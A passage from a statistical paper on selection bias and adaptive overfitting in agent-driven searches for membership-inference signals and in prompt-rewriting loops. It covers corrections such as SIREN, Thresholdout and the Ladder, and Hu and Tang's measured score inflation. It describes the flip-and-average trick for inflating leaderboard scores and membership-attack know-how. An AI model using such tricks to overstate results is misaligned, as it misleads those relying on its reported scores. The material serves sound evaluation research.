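Claims about attacks usually need only a lower bound, because the concern is that a signal is weaker than reported. *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) derives a one-sided version of the hybrid for independent normal data. For the clear winner, its 95% lower bound is 0.574, against 0.538 from the one-sided simultaneous method. In the close race, the hybrid bound drops to 0.524, while the simultaneous bound is still 0.538. A researcher should choose one method before seeing the scores, because computing both and reporting the more favourable bound would introduce another small winner's curse.

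To use the conditional and hybrid methods, one must also know the rule that picked the winner. The rule can use a different score from the reported one. For example, NUS AutoMIA ranks signals by a composite score. If its list of signals had been fixed, one could condition on winning by that score and still get an interval for the AUC, as long as both scores are roughly normal and their covariance is known. But if a person picks the signal with the most plausible explanation from the top five, only the simultaneous intervals remain valid.

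Rink and Brannath's own method is simultaneous and doesn't assume normal errors. It resamples the evaluation items with replacement, typically 2,000 times for AUC, and recomputes every candidate's AUC in each resample. It converts each AUC to a percentile among that candidate's own resampled values and records the highest percentile in each resample. These highest percentiles determine how strict the test must be to allow for the choice. The method then reweights the items to gradually lower the winner's AUC until the measured AUC would be too surprising by that stricter standard. The reweighted AUC at that point is the lower bound.

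Rink and Brannath simulated 5,000 datasets for each setting and found these bounds reliable and slightly conservative for AUC. On a breast-cancer dataset with 175 evaluation cases, the chosen model had an AUC of 0.994, and the lower bound was 0.983 or 0.984, depending on how many models were compared. Such bounds would suit the NUS results on LLaVA's 64-word texts, where the best baseline and the agent's winner both exceed 0.99 and a normal interval would extend past 1.

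### What splitting the sample costs

Sample splitting needs none of this, because a held-out score is unbiased regardless of the errors or the selection rule. But if the researcher picks the winning signal on 125 members and 125 non-members and tests it on the other 250 items, each step uses only half of the data.

To compare the approaches, suppose that one of the 100 signals has a true AUC of 0.60 and the other 99 are no better than chance. The table gives the chance that each method identifies the real signal with a one-sided 5% test. For splitting, the real signal has to score highest on the first half of the data and then pass the test on the second.

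| Correlation of the errors | All items, Bonferroni | All items, exact threshold | Split in half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72% | 73% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 72% | 80% | 78% |
| 0.8 | 72% | 90% | 87% |

With independent errors, splitting is clearly worse, mainly because the real signal is chosen only 59% of the time using the first half of the items, compared with about 90% using all 500. The chosen signal's true AUC averages 0.559 with half of the items and 0.590 with all of them. Andrews and colleagues found a similar loss in simulations based on JOBSTART, where choosing a site on half of the data lowered the chosen site's average effect by $514, or more than a quarter.

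At a correlation of 0.8, the shared noise no longer affects the choice, and the real signal is almost always chosen even on half of the items. Splitting then does nearly as well as the exact threshold and much better than Bonferroni. Since variants of similar ideas tend to have correlated errors, holding out half of the items may be less of a disadvantage in practice than the statistical literature on independent options suggests. A researcher who doesn't want to estimate a covariance matrix can therefore split the sample with little loss.

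The two approaches may also give intervals for different signals, because using all the items means choosing the signal on the full sample, while splitting means choosing it on half. If a researcher splits the sample, then chooses again using all 500 items and gets a different signal, publishing it with the old score would report an estimate for the wrong signal.

### SIREN: a shortlist and repeated splits

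A compromise is to run an unrestricted search on one set of items, freeze a shortlist of its best candidates, and use a separate set to correct only for the choice within the shortlist. For a shortlist of ten, Bonferroni's threshold on 250 members and 250 non-members is 0.567 instead of 0.585. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) developed a method of this type, SIREN, for language-model benchmarks. Their candidates are prompts and other configurations that an automatic tuner produced.

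SIREN starts with a frozen shortlist and an evaluation pool that the tuner has never used. It splits the pool at random into a scoring half and a held-out half, and repeats this ten times with new splits. In split $r$, let $s_{rk}$ be candidate $k$'s average score on the scoring half and $t_{rk}$ its average on the held-out half. Instead of picking the candidate with the highest $s_{rk}$, SIREN gives every candidate a softmax weight,

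$$q_{rk}=\frac{e^{s_{rk}/\tau}}{\sum_l e^{s_{rl}/\tau}},$$

and reports the weighted held-out score, averaged over the $R$ splits:

$$\hat\theta=\frac1R\sum_{r=1}^{R}\sum_k q_{rk}\,t_{rk}.$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights favour the top-scoring signal. At a low temperature the weighting approaches selecting only that signal, and at a high one it approaches a plain average of the shortlist.

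The uncertainty is harder to compute because each item can affect the held-out scores in some splits and the weights in others. SIREN calculates each item's total contribution through both routes, multiplies each contribution by an independent standard normal draw and adds up the results. It repeats the multiplication and addition 2,000 times, a method called a multiplier bootstrap, to find how much the estimate would vary with a different pool without rerunning the tuner.

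The simulations show why Zhang and colleagues prefer soft weights. With two candidates of slightly different quality, picking the higher scorer in every split gave 95% intervals that contained the target as little as 89.8% of the time. The winner varied between splits, and the bootstrap did not account for that variation. With softmax weights, coverage stayed between 93.7% and 96.0%. In another simulation, 50 equally good candidates shared 500 items. An ordinary 95% interval around the winner's score contained the true value only 49.3% of the time, compared with 94.4% for SIREN's interval.

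They also simulated a comparison between two equally good systems on the same items. When one reported the best of 50 candidates and the other the best of three, the first scored higher 94% of the time.

### The winner's score or the shortlist's average?

The main experiment covered 176 combinations of 11 language models, two MMLU-Pro subjects (mathematics and law), two tuning methods and four budgets. Each shortlist had six or ten prompts, and each pool had 1,251 mathematics questions or 1,101 law questions. The highest observed score differed from a common reference value by 1.85 percentage points on average, and SIREN differed by 0.24.

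Most of this apparently large winner's curse comes from the reference value, which is the expected result of SIREN's own weighting. The experiment uses a temperature of 1, and accuracies lie between 0 and 1, so the weights barely differ. A prompt with 30% accuracy gets only 1.105 times the weight of one with 20%. The reference value is therefore close to the shortlist's average accuracy, which the best prompt should exceed even without a winner's curse.

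Zhang and colleagues address this in an appendix, where they compare each method with its own target. The highest observed score is then off by 0.22 points and SIREN by 0.24, and both give the correct answer on whether tuning helped in 165 of the 176 combinations. But the targets come from resampling the same table of scores and treating its averages as the truth, so any luck the winner had on these questions counts as real ability. These figures therefore don't show that the winner's curse was small. The 0.22 measures how much worse a prompt one would pick, on average, from a resampled table.

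A separate check on law questions with one model did use unseen items. SIREN's estimate was 32.69%, and the same weighted rule scored 32.03% on the outer test questions. The 0.66-point difference is small, but it comes from a single configuration.

For membership signals, the temperature is a more serious problem. In the list with one real signal at 0.60 and 99 worthless ones, a temperature of 1 gives the real signal only 1.1% of the weight, even if every score is exact. SIREN's target would then be an AUC of 0.501, or 0.511 with a shortlist of ten that includes the real signal. An auditor who deploys the winner would learn almost nothing about its AUC from either number.

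Lowering the temperature to 0.01 would give the real signal more than 99% of the weight if the scores were exact. But on a scoring half with 125 members and 125 non-members, each AUC has a standard error of about 0.037, several times the temperature. The weights would then jump from one signal to another between splits, much as they do when one simply picks the winner, and the smooth approximation behind SIREN's intervals would no longer hold. With this few items, no temperature gives both a target close to the winner's AUC and a reliable interval near a tie.

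There is also a mismatch in the score itself. SIREN's theory covers averages of per-item scores, such as whether a model answered each question correctly. An AUC is an average over pairs, and a member has no score until one compares it with the non-members. DeLong's $V_k(i)$ and $W_k(j)$ can fill this gap, since they are per-item contributions to an AUC. To adapt the multiplier bootstrap, draw one standard normal number $\zeta$ for every item and compute, for every signal,

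$$G_k=\frac{1}{n_M}\sum_{i}\zeta_i\big(V_k(i)-\hat A_k\big)+\frac{1}{n_N}\sum_{j}\zeta_j\big(W_k(j)-\hat A_k\big).$$

Every signal uses the same $\zeta$ for the same item, so the simulated errors have the correlations that DeLong's formula estimates. The researcher divides each $G_k$ by its signal's standard error, records the largest ratio, and repeats the simulation a few thousand times. The 95th percentile of the recorded ratios is the number of standard errors to subtract from the winner's AUC to get a simultaneous lower bound. To bound gains over a baseline, the researcher first subtracts the baseline's contributions from each signal's. This method doesn't need soft weights or repeated splits, and the bound applies to the signal that the researcher will use.

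When the list of signals is fixed, the correlation between them is manageable. The researcher can estimate it from the same 500 items or, if the estimate seems unreliable, use Bonferroni's threshold, which is only 0.017 higher than the exact one at a correlation of 0.8. The researcher can also compute a covariance matrix for the 100 scored signals in an agent's log, but that matrix is incomplete if the agent wrote later signals in response to earlier scores. A different draw of items would then have led the agent to write different signals, which the matrix doesn't include.

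## When each new signal is built from earlier scores

The corrections for a fixed list of signals don't cover an adaptive search, in which the agent writes later signals in response to earlier scores. The best score can then be much further from that signal's true performance than we would expect from the number of signals in the log.

### Flip and average

In the running example, 100 worthless signals with independent errors are scored on 250 members and 250 non-members, and the best of them has an expected AUC of 0.565. The agent could then use the scores to build one more signal by reversing every signal whose AUC was below 0.5, converting each signal's values to ranks between 0 and 1, and averaging all 100.

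A normal error has an average size of 0.798 standard errors, so after the reversals each signal has an AUC of about 0.5206 on these items. With ranks, the gap between the average member and the average non-member equals the AUC minus 0.5, or 0.0206. Ranks spread evenly from 0 to 1 have a standard deviation of 0.289, which makes the gap 0.071 standard deviations. Averaging $K$ signals leaves the gap unchanged and divides the standard deviation by $\sqrt K$. For 100 signals the gap therefore grows to 0.71 standard deviations, and the AUC of the average is $\Phi(0.71/\sqrt2)$, or 0.69. With $n$ items in each class, the general formula is

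$$\hat A_{\text{average}}\approx\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{2K}{\pi n}}\right).$$

On fresh items, each reversal is as likely to be wrong as right, and the combined signal averages 0.5.

| Worthless signals scored | Best one picked | All flipped and averaged |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.540 | 0.563 |
| 100 | 0.565 | 0.693 |
| 400 | 0.577 | 0.844 |
| 1,000 | 0.584 | 0.945 |

The excess from picking the best signal grows roughly with $\sqrt{\ln K}$, which barely increases after the first hundred signals, while the excess from averaging grows with $\sqrt K$ until the AUC gets close to 1.

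In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) described the same trick as an attack on machine-learning competitions. A competitor submits $k$ random lists of labels, keeps those that the public leaderboard scores as at least half right, and submits their majority vote. The leaderboard overstates the vote's accuracy by order $\sqrt{k/n}$. In their simulation, the leaderboard used 4,000 of 12,000 labels. The final submission appeared much better than chance on Kaggle's standard leaderboard, but its error on the other 8,000 labels stayed close to one half.

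This is why, in *The Generic Holdout*, the number of questions that $n$ items can support is exponential in $n$ when the questions are fixed in advance, but only linear in $n$ when each question can depend on earlier answers. $K/n$ has to stay small, and it is much too large in a search for 100 signals on a few hundred items.

### Counting the signals that could have been tried

The agent's log in this example has 101 entries. The Bonferroni threshold for 101 signals is 0.585, which the last signal, the combined one, easily exceeds even though it is worthless. The correction fails because that signal was not specified before the scores came in.

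One can repair the Bonferroni correction by counting every signal that the agent might have built. There are $2^{100}$ ways to choose which signals to reverse, which gives a fixed list of about $1.3\times10^{30}$ possible averages. With that many candidates, the Bonferroni threshold rises to roughly 0.80, so 0.693 no longer passes.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) generalized this in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. If everything an analyst has learned from the data fits into $k$ bits, their next step can take at most $2^k$ forms. If each form would mislead with probability at most $\beta$, the step they actually take misleads with probability at most $2^k\beta$. The reversals use 100 bits, one for each signal.

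An agent that sees numerical scores can learn far more. If it reads each AUC to three decimals and about 100 values are plausible each time, there are $10^{198}$ possible histories after 99 scores. The Bonferroni threshold for that many signals is above 1, so no AUC could pass. This worst case assumes that every history leads to a different next signal. In a real search, many histories would lead an agent to the same idea, but the number can't be determined from the log.

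### Small changes add up

Close variants were the safest among the fixed lists. The best of 100 worthless variants whose errors all have a correlation of 0.95 averages only 0.514. But close variants can be dangerous in an adaptive search.

Suppose an agent starts with a worthless signal and changes it slightly at each step, so that each new signal has a correlation of 0.95 with the one it was built from. The agent keeps the new signal if it scores higher and discards it otherwise. The changes are random, and none improves the true AUC. After 100 proposals, the surviving signal has a measured AUC of about 0.64.

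Each accepted change improves the score partly by luck, and the next change builds on it. After 100 proposals, about 29 have been accepted, and the current signal's correlation with the original has fallen to about 0.2. Variants on a fixed list stay close to the original signal, whereas a lineage can move far from it through small changes, each chosen because it raises the score on these particular items.

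An agent's edits are not random changes of equal size. A short program has a limited number of parts to adjust, and some edits really do improve or worsen it. The figure of 0.64 therefore illustrates how drift accumulates and is not a forecast for any actual system.

### The experiment with 10,000 useless variables

*The reusable holdout*, a 2015 paper in *Science* by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, examines whether people can safely reuse held-out data while adapting their analysis to earlier results. It first shows how badly ordinary reuse can go, using a simulation with 10,000 training items and 10,000 held-out items. Each item had 10,000 random variables and a random label of +1 or −1. Since the labels had nothing to do with the variables, no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%.

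The simulated analyst followed a procedure that seemed sensible. The analyst computed each variable's correlation with the label on the training set and on the held-out set, and kept the variable only if the two correlations had the same sign and both were at least one standard error from zero. Of the variables kept, the analyst took the $k$ with the largest training correlations and combined them in a vote, using the sign of each correlation to set the direction of that variable's vote.

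With 500 variables, the classifier's accuracy averaged just over 63% on both the training set and the held-out set over 100 runs, but on fresh data it was no better than guessing. The variables had been chosen partly using the held-out set, so the matching accuracies would have falsely reassured anyone who didn't know this.

The flip-and-average arithmetic reproduces this result. A worthless variable that passes the check has an average held-out correlation of 1.53 standard errors, or 0.0153. Summing 500 of them shifts the vote by $\sqrt{500}\times0.0153=0.34$ standard deviations, and $\Phi(0.34)$ is 63%. Cross-validation and the bootstrap would not have helped, as Dwork and colleagues point out, because both methods would still use the same items to choose the variables and judge the classifier.

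### Thresholdout

Their remedy puts an algorithm called Thresholdout between the analyst and the held-out set. The analyst can use the training set freely. To check an average, such as a classifier's accuracy, the analyst submits it to Thresholdout. The algorithm has a threshold $T$, a noise scale $\lambda$ and a budget $B$, and it draws all its noise from the Laplace distribution, which is symmetric and has a sharp peak at zero.

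1. At the start, Thresholdout adds noise of scale $2\lambda$ to $T$.
2. For each submission, it computes the average on both sets and compares the difference with the noisy threshold plus fresh noise of scale $4\lambda$.
3. If the difference is smaller, it returns the training average, so the analyst learns only that the two sets roughly agree.
4. If the difference is larger, it returns the held-out average plus noise of scale $\lambda$, draws new noise for the threshold and reduces the budget by one.
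5. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

The noise makes the answers differentially private, which means that replacing any one held-out item hardly changes the probability of any answer. The guarantee also covers anything the analyst derives from the answers, including the design of the next submission, so that design can't depend much on the quirks of the particular items either.

With the right settings, Thresholdout's answers to $m$ submissions are all within $\tau$ of the truth with probability $1-\beta$, until $B$ of the submissions have overfitted the training set by more than $\tau/2$. The number of held-out items this takes grows as

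$$\frac{\ln(m/\beta)}{\tau^2}\cdot\min\!\Big\{B,\ \sqrt{B\,\ln\!\big(\ln(m/\beta)/\tau\big)}\Big\}.$$

A fixed list would also need the first factor, and adaptivity adds the second. Hardt (2015), in a blog post also called *The reusable holdout*, summarises the limit by saying that the maximum number of uses grows roughly with the square of the number of items.

In the 10,000-variable simulation, Thresholdout stopped the overfitting. The accuracy it reported could still be wrong by up to 0.04, because it returns the training accuracy whenever the training and holdout accuracies differ by less than the threshold, which was 0.04. In a second simulation, 20 of the variables carried real information about the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier using Thresholdout.

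### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's method, the Ladder, reports only the best score so far, and changes it only when a new submission is clearly better. They wrote it for losses, but the version described here uses AUC. The Ladder stores a best score $R$ and has a fixed step $\eta$. When a new signal arrives, it computes the signal's AUC on the protected items. If the AUC is above $R+\eta$, it rounds the AUC to the nearest multiple of $\eta$, stores the result as the new $R$ and reports it. Otherwise it reports the old $R$, so the agent doesn't learn by how much the new signal fell short.

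The proof counts histories. A score between 0 and 1 can rise by $\eta$ only about $1/\eta$ times, so one can describe a whole search by saying when the few increases happened and what the new values were. For average losses on $n$ items, the chance that the reported score after $t$ submissions differs from the true best by more than $\varepsilon+\eta$ is at most

$$\exp\!\Big(-2\varepsilon^2n+\big(\tfrac1\eta+2\big)\log\tfrac{4t}{\eta}+1\Big).$$

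With the best choice of $\eta$, the error scales as the cube root of $\log(kn)/n$, where $k$ is the total number of models the analyst submits. There is no limit on $k$, and the error grows only with its logarithm.

Blum and Hardt also proved that no method can achieve a worst-case error below order $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$, even for a list fixed in advance. So the Ladder can prevent the extra error of flip-and-average, but it does not remove the ordinary winner's curse. If an agent submitted 100 independent worthless signals, the Ladder's final score would still be well above 0.5.

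### What the noise would cost with 500 items

Neither guarantee comes close to covering a search for membership signals. Suppose an evaluator wants errors below 0.02 for 100 signals, with 95% confidence. Thresholdout's theorem requires about 35 million held-out items, even if the budget allows only one overfitted signal, and the Ladder's bound requires nearly five million. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number the Ladder needs also grows in proportion to the number of accounts a competitor uses. A team that runs ten searches against the same items has, in effect, ten accounts.

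Such constants are very cautious, and Dwork and colleagues say the theoretical values are not meant for direct use. Their simulation used a threshold of 0.04, or four standard errors of a correlation on 10,000 items. On 250 members and 250 non-members, four standard errors of an AUC is 0.10. Suppose a signal's AUC is 0.06 lower on the held-out items than on the search set, about the average drop Liu and colleagues measured for NUS AutoMIA. With a threshold of 0.10, Thresholdout would usually return the search-set AUC unchanged.

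Less noise wouldn't solve the problem. An AUC on 500 items has a standard error of 0.026 near 0.5, so the AUC of even one signal chosen in advance can easily be off by more than 0.02. Replacing one of the 250 members can also change an AUC by up to 1/250, compared with 1/500 for an average over all 500 items, so a private AUC would need twice as much noise as a private average.

Blum and Hardt's practical version of the Ladder adds no noise and has no parameters to set. It accepts a new submission if its score beats the best so far by more than one standard error of the difference between them. For AUCs, with the standard error from DeLong's formula, the improvement must exceed about 0.016 when the two scores' errors have a correlation of 0.8, and about 0.008 when the correlation is 0.95. A true gain of 0.02 would pass about 60% of the time at the lower correlation and 93% at the higher,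 so this version is usable with a few hundred items.

Blum and Hardt acknowledge that this version of the Ladder offers only heuristic protection, because its significance test ignores adaptivity and the number of attempts. They argue that each success makes the next one less likely by a constant factor, so $k$ random submissions can produce only about $\log k$ successes. That argument works for unrelated submissions, but when submissions are close variants, the standard error of the difference is small, so the step shrinks too. In the example of an agent that makes 100 small changes, this version would lower the final AUC only from about 0.64 to 0.60.

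Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, restrict the feedback further for research agents. After each submission, the agent learns only whether it beat the best so far. The search stops after a set number of improvements, seven in their experiments. The first submission always counts as an improvement, so with $T$ submissions the history up to the $j$-th improvement is one of at most

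$$N_j=\binom{T-1}{j-1}$$

possibilities. For 50 submissions and seven improvements that is about 14 million. With 5,000 validation items, their interval for accuracy widens from 2.4 percentage points either side at the first improvement to 4.7 at the seventh. With 500 items the same formula gives 7.5 and 14.9 points.

The method could still show that a strong signal beats guessing. With 100 submissions, there are 1.1 billion possible histories at the seventh improvement, and with 250 items in each class, the threshold is an AUC of about 0.675. But the limit on improvements is essential. The agent that reaches an AUC of 0.64 through small changes uses only this kind of yes-or-no feedback, and it takes about 29 improvements to get there. If it had to stop at the seventh, its AUC would usually be below 0.54.

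### An agent that reads the whole record

The agents in Emory AutoMIA receive much more than one bit of information. The Exploiter, which modifies earlier signals, sees their scores, ancestry and written analyses. It is instructed to explain why previous attempts failed and to propose something better than all of them.

The Analyzer works from the idea, the code and the results, without access to the labelled texts, so anything it writes about these particular items must come from the scores. But a 300-word explanation of why a signal with an AUC of 0.61 did better than its parent will still steer the next few designs, even if the difference was noise.

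Error messages can carry information from the items more directly. When a program crashes, the system passes the last 20 lines of the error output to the agent that repairs the code. Python errors often quote the value that caused them, so the agent could see a fragment of a search-half text. The fragment would have no label and would probably do little harm, but a count of scores would not include it.

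The drift should be slower than if every design built on the one before it, because a third of the designs start from scratch and the Exploiter doesn't always extend the current leader. The search can't inflate the scores that Tran and colleagues report from the test half, however much it adapts.

The main results for NUS AutoMIA have no such protection. Adaptivity could also explain why scores fell further in its separate held-out test than expected from selection alone, but a single split is too noisy to tell. Repeating the search on several random splits would better estimate the total inflation, and scoring one fixed list of signals on the same splits would show how much of it comes from selection alone.

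### When one item's signal depends on the others

An adaptive search makes the choice of signal depend on the items. A signal can also make the items' values depend on one another, and then even a held-out AUC needs more care. Emory's best signal for GitHub code may be of this kind. It collects every three-word sequence, or trigram, in the 100 continuations of a text and computes

$$f=\sum_{t}\log\frac{1}{\mathrm{freq}(t)\,r(t)},$$

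where $r(t)$ is the number of continuations that contain trigram $t$ and $\mathrm{freq}(t)$ is how common the trigram is in general.

The paper gives conflicting accounts of where $\mathrm{freq}(t)$ comes from. In the agent's summary, it comes from every continuation of every text in the dataset. In the formal description, it comes from a table computed beforehand from a reference corpus, with a value of 1 for any trigram missing from the table. The code specification rules out both a shared pool and a table loaded from a file, because the function receives one text at a time, must rely only on its input and common libraries, and may not read files or keep global state. Unless it had a table built in, a program that followed these rules literally would have to set every frequency to 1.

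In that case the signal is just $-\sum_t\log r(t)$. If the model has memorised a 60-word ending and writes it out in all 100 continuations, there are 58 trigrams with $r=100$ and the signal is −267. If all 100 continuations are completely different, it is 0. The memorised text gets the lower value, although a higher value is supposed to indicate a member.

Real frequencies don't reverse this comparison, because $r(t)$ is in the denominator and a repeated trigram counts for less. The formula also never uses the real ending of the text. It mostly measures how varied the model's continuations are, so the GitHub AUC of 0.750 is weaker evidence of memorisation than the gap between Pythia and OPT suggested.

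If the frequencies do come from the pooled continuations, three further problems arise. The first is that Hanley and McNeil's and DeLong's formulas for the standard error treat the items as independent, but here the items share a frequency table. If two files from the same software project lead the model to write the same unusual trigrams, each file makes the other's trigrams look more common, so both values fall. A different draw of files would also produce a different table, and the formulas leave out that variation.

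The jackknife would give a better estimate of the standard error. It leaves out one item at a time, rebuilds the table without it, recomputes the AUC and combines the changes into a standard error. If files from the same project resemble one another, it should leave out a whole project at a time. The ordinary bootstrap would be misleading here because it draws some items twice, which makes their rarest trigrams look twice as common as they are.

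Second, the AUC would depend on the mix of members and non-members. Suppose one trigram appears for 20% of members and 5% of non-members, and another has those rates reversed. In a balanced pool, each appears for 12.5% of the texts, so both get the same weight. If only a tenth of the pool are members, the rates are 6.5% and 18.5%. The trigram typical of members is then rarer in the pool, so its weight exceeds the other's by $\ln(18.5/6.5)$, or 1.05. Members' signals would rise relative to non-members' with no change in what the model wrote. An auditor with a single disputed file would have no pool from which to compute the weights.

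The third problem is keeping search and test items separate. A table built from the search half and then frozen does this. A table built from the test half while scoring the test half uses no labels, so it doesn't bring back the winner's curse, but the resulting AUC is for the signal combined with a pool of that size and mix. If one table covers both halves, test items have influenced the search scores and may have changed which signal won, so the proof that a held-out score is unbiased no longer applies. The bias is probably small because the table contains no labels, but the formulas for a clean split don't give its size.

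A program that ignored the ban on global state could cause a much bigger problem. Suppose it adds each text's trigrams to a running count, and the evaluation scores all the members before the non-members. The members' trigrams would look rare because the count was still small when the program reached them, and a worthless signal could get a high AUC on both halves. Tran and colleagues checked the winning programs by hand, which would probably have caught this. An evaluator can also test for it automatically by scoring every text once on its own in a fresh process and once in a shuffled batch, with any random seed fixed. If a text's value changes, the signal depends on something other than that text and the model's output.

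## Prompt-rewriting loops: search scores measured against 600 unseen items

In theory, an adaptive search can inflate its best score far more than a fixed list of the same length. The published results for Emory AutoMIA and NUS AutoMIA are too sparse to show how much this happens in practice. In October 2026, Hu and Tang measured the inflation in a simpler kind of adaptive search, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites its own instructions. They scored the final instructions on 600 items the search never used. The search scores were 13 to 20 percentage points too high when the search set had 16 items, and 1 to 5 points too high when it had 256.

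### How the loop works

Each loop starts from a one-sentence instruction such as "Classify the question." In the main experiments, the same model, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, follows the instruction and rewrites it. In each of 20 rounds, the model reads the current instruction (the incumbent), a description of the task and four of its mistakes, then writes four new versions. The loop scores all four on the search set and keeps the best one if it beats the incumbent, a rule called greedy acceptance.

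The three tasks are sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting messages from bank customers into 77 types (Banking77), and solving school maths problems (GSM8K).

The score in these loops is accuracy rather than AUC. Although accuracy averages over items and AUC over pairs of items, the theory of picking a winner applies to both because it assumes only that errors are roughly normal and partly shared between candidates. The sizes of the errors have to be converted, however. The difference between a rewrite and the incumbent had a variance of 0.03 to 0.2 per item. With a variance of 0.1, a gain measured on 256 items has a standard error of 0.020 (2.0 points). The difference between two weak attack signals, scored on 250 members and 250 non-members, has a standard error of 0.026 if their errors have a correlation of 0.5 and 0.016 if it is 0.8. These standard errors match those of gains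 measured on about 150 and 375 of Hu and Tang's items, respectively, so their results with 256 items are a better guide to attack searches than their results with 16.

### How much of the winner's lead is real

Let $\Delta_k$ be the true gain of rewrite $k$ over the incumbent. Hu and Tang model the measured gain as

$$\hat\Delta_k=\Delta_k+C+\eta_k.$$

The true gains in a round vary around a mean $\mu$ with standard deviation $s$. The individual error $\eta_k$, with standard deviation $e_\eta$, differs for each rewrite. All four rewrites share the error $C$, because the loop subtracts the same incumbent score from each of their scores. If the incumbent scored too high on the search set by chance, this lowers all four measured gains by the same amount.

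The shared error can't change which rewrite scores highest. To see how much of the winner's lead is real, compare it with the average rewrite in its round, which cancels $C$. The measured differences that remain come partly from true differences, with variance $s^2$, and partly from individual errors, with variance $e_\eta^2$. On average, the real share of a measured lead is

$$h=\frac{s^2}{s^2+e_\eta^2}.$$

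This is the shrinkage ratio. Animal breeders use the same kind of ratio to predict how much of the selected parents' advantage will appear in their offspring. With $K$ rewrites, the winner's measured lead averages $\kappa_K\sqrt{s^2+e_\eta^2}$, where $\kappa_K$ is again the expected maximum of $K$ standard normals. The winner's measured gain therefore overstates its true gain by

$$(1-h)\,\kappa_K\sqrt{s^2+e_\eta^2}+\mathbb{E}[C]$$

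on average, and $\mathbb{E}[C]$ is zero if the search items are fresh.

Suppose the true gains average −7 points with a standard deviation of 7, close to what Hu and Tang found for later rewrites by the 7B model on TREC. Suppose also that the two kinds of error combined have a standard deviation of 7 points, which is plausible for 16 items. Then $h$ is 0.5. The best of four rewrites leads the average one by $1.03\times9.9=10.2$ points on the search set, and half of that lead is real. The winner therefore appears to gain 3.2 points but actually loses 1.9. With 256 items, the errors are a quarter as large, $h$ rises to 0.94, and the overstatement falls from 5.1 points to 0.4.

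Greedy acceptance makes the overstatement larger, because the loop keeps the winner only if its measured gain is positive, which is more likely when $C$ is high. In the 16-item example, the loop accepts the winner in about 62% of rounds. The accepted rewrites appear to gain 9.2 points on average but actually lose about half a point.

A negative average gain is realistic. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but only 4% to 39% of later rewrites improved on the current prompt, depending on the model and task.

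Hu and Tang compared the model with the rewrites their loops accepted in the first round, when the search set was still fresh. They took $\mu$ and $s$ from separate pilot runs.

| Search items | Predicted overstatement | Measured overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 9.0 | 9.1 |
| 64 | 3.8 | 3.2 |
| 256 | 1.3 | 0.1 |

The close match at 16 items is partly luck. For the 1.5B model, the prediction was too high on TREC (5.9 points, against a measured 1.9) and too low on Banking77 (7.0, against 12.9). Each of those averages covers only four to six accepted rewrites.

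### A lucky incumbent is harder to beat

After the first acceptance, the search set is no longer fresh, and $\mathbb{E}[C]$ is no longer zero. Suppose the incumbent's search score is 10 points too high. A rewrite that is truly 5 points better, but whose score isn't inflated by luck, will score 5 points lower than the incumbent, so the loop will reject it. Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in. Its strength depends on how much of the incumbent's luck carries over to its rewrites. A close variant gets most of the same items right by the same luck, so the incumbent's inflated score puts it at almost no disadvantage. This is why a search that makes many tiny changes can keep drifting upwards.

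The later rounds fit this account. With 16 items, rewrites that replaced a previously selected instruction overstated their gains by 5.2 points on average, compared with 9.7 under the fresh-data model. Inflation relative to the starting instruction kept growing, but more and more slowly, averaging 7.6 points in the first three rounds, 11.8 in rounds 4 to 10 and 13.6 after that.

It is less clear that lock-in does much harm. In runs where Hu and Tang scored every rewrite on the 600 unseen items, the share that beat the incumbent on the search set fell from 61% in the first round to 1.7% in the second half of the run. The share that beat it by more than 1.8 points (about one standard error) on the unseen items fell almost as far, from 32% to 2.3%. So most of the late rejections were probably right.

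Drawing a new search set every round would prevent lock-in, but it may do more harm than good. In one small test on TREC, with 64 items and three runs of each kind, the loops with new items accepted 33 rewrites, compared with 16 for the loops that reused their items. Their final gain on unseen items was smaller, at 14.4 points compared with 21.3. When most proposed rewrites are harmful, a current prompt that is hard to beat offers some protection.

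Unlike these loops, Emory AutoMIA's attack search has no single incumbent and draws its parents from many high-scoring signals. A signal that scores well by luck therefore can't block the search as a lucky incumbent can, but it can still produce more offspring than its true performance warrants and be reported as the winner.

### The pre-registered runs

Hu and Tang wrote down their hypotheses before the main study, which covered four combinations of model and task with eight random seeds each. They drew a new set of 600 unseen items. They took the mistakes shown to the model from a separate pool, so that a larger search set improved the scoring without giving the model more information. Each cell in the table of results for greedy acceptance gives the true gain over the starting instruction, followed by the final inflation, in points.

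| Model and task | 16 search items | 64 search items | 256 search items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 / 17.3 | 18.5 / 8.0 | 24.2 / 1.4 |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0 / 16.6 | 19.8 / 5.4 | 20.4 / 1.3 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 / 13.2 | 0.0 / 5.3 | −0.5 / 2.7 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 / 19.6 | −1.1 / 12.2 | 3.1 / 4.9 |

Inflation fell in every row as the number of search items increased. Going from 16 items to 256 reduced it by about 15 points in three of the four settings and by 10.5 points on Banking77, where the reduction was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.058).

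A larger search set also led to better instructions on TREC, but not on GSM8K or Banking77. It can help only if some of the model's rewrites improve on the original instruction. On Banking77 with a 16-item search set, search scores rose by 12.5 points while accuracy on unseen items fell slightly, so search scores can rise even when the instructions don't improve.

The number of accepted changes is just as uninformative. In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) calculate how many changes a loop accepts when no proposal helps and the errors are independent. If the loop tests four rewrites a round, the chance that round $t$ produces a new best score is $4/(4t+1)$, which gives 3.3 expected acceptances over 20 rounds. Hu and Tang's 16-item loops averaged 2.2 acceptances.

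### A reported gain of 38.8 points that was really 19.2

The same pattern appears in two widely used prompt optimisers. GEPA rewrites instructions after reflecting on failures. It scores its candidates on the same validation items throughout the run and returns the one that does best on them. MIPROv2 has a model propose a set of instructions at the start, then searches among them. Hu and Tang ran both with newer Qwen models and five seeds. Each cell below gives the gain on the validation set, then the gain on the 600 unseen items.

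| Optimiser and starting point | Task | 16 validation items | 256 validation items |
|---|---|---|---|
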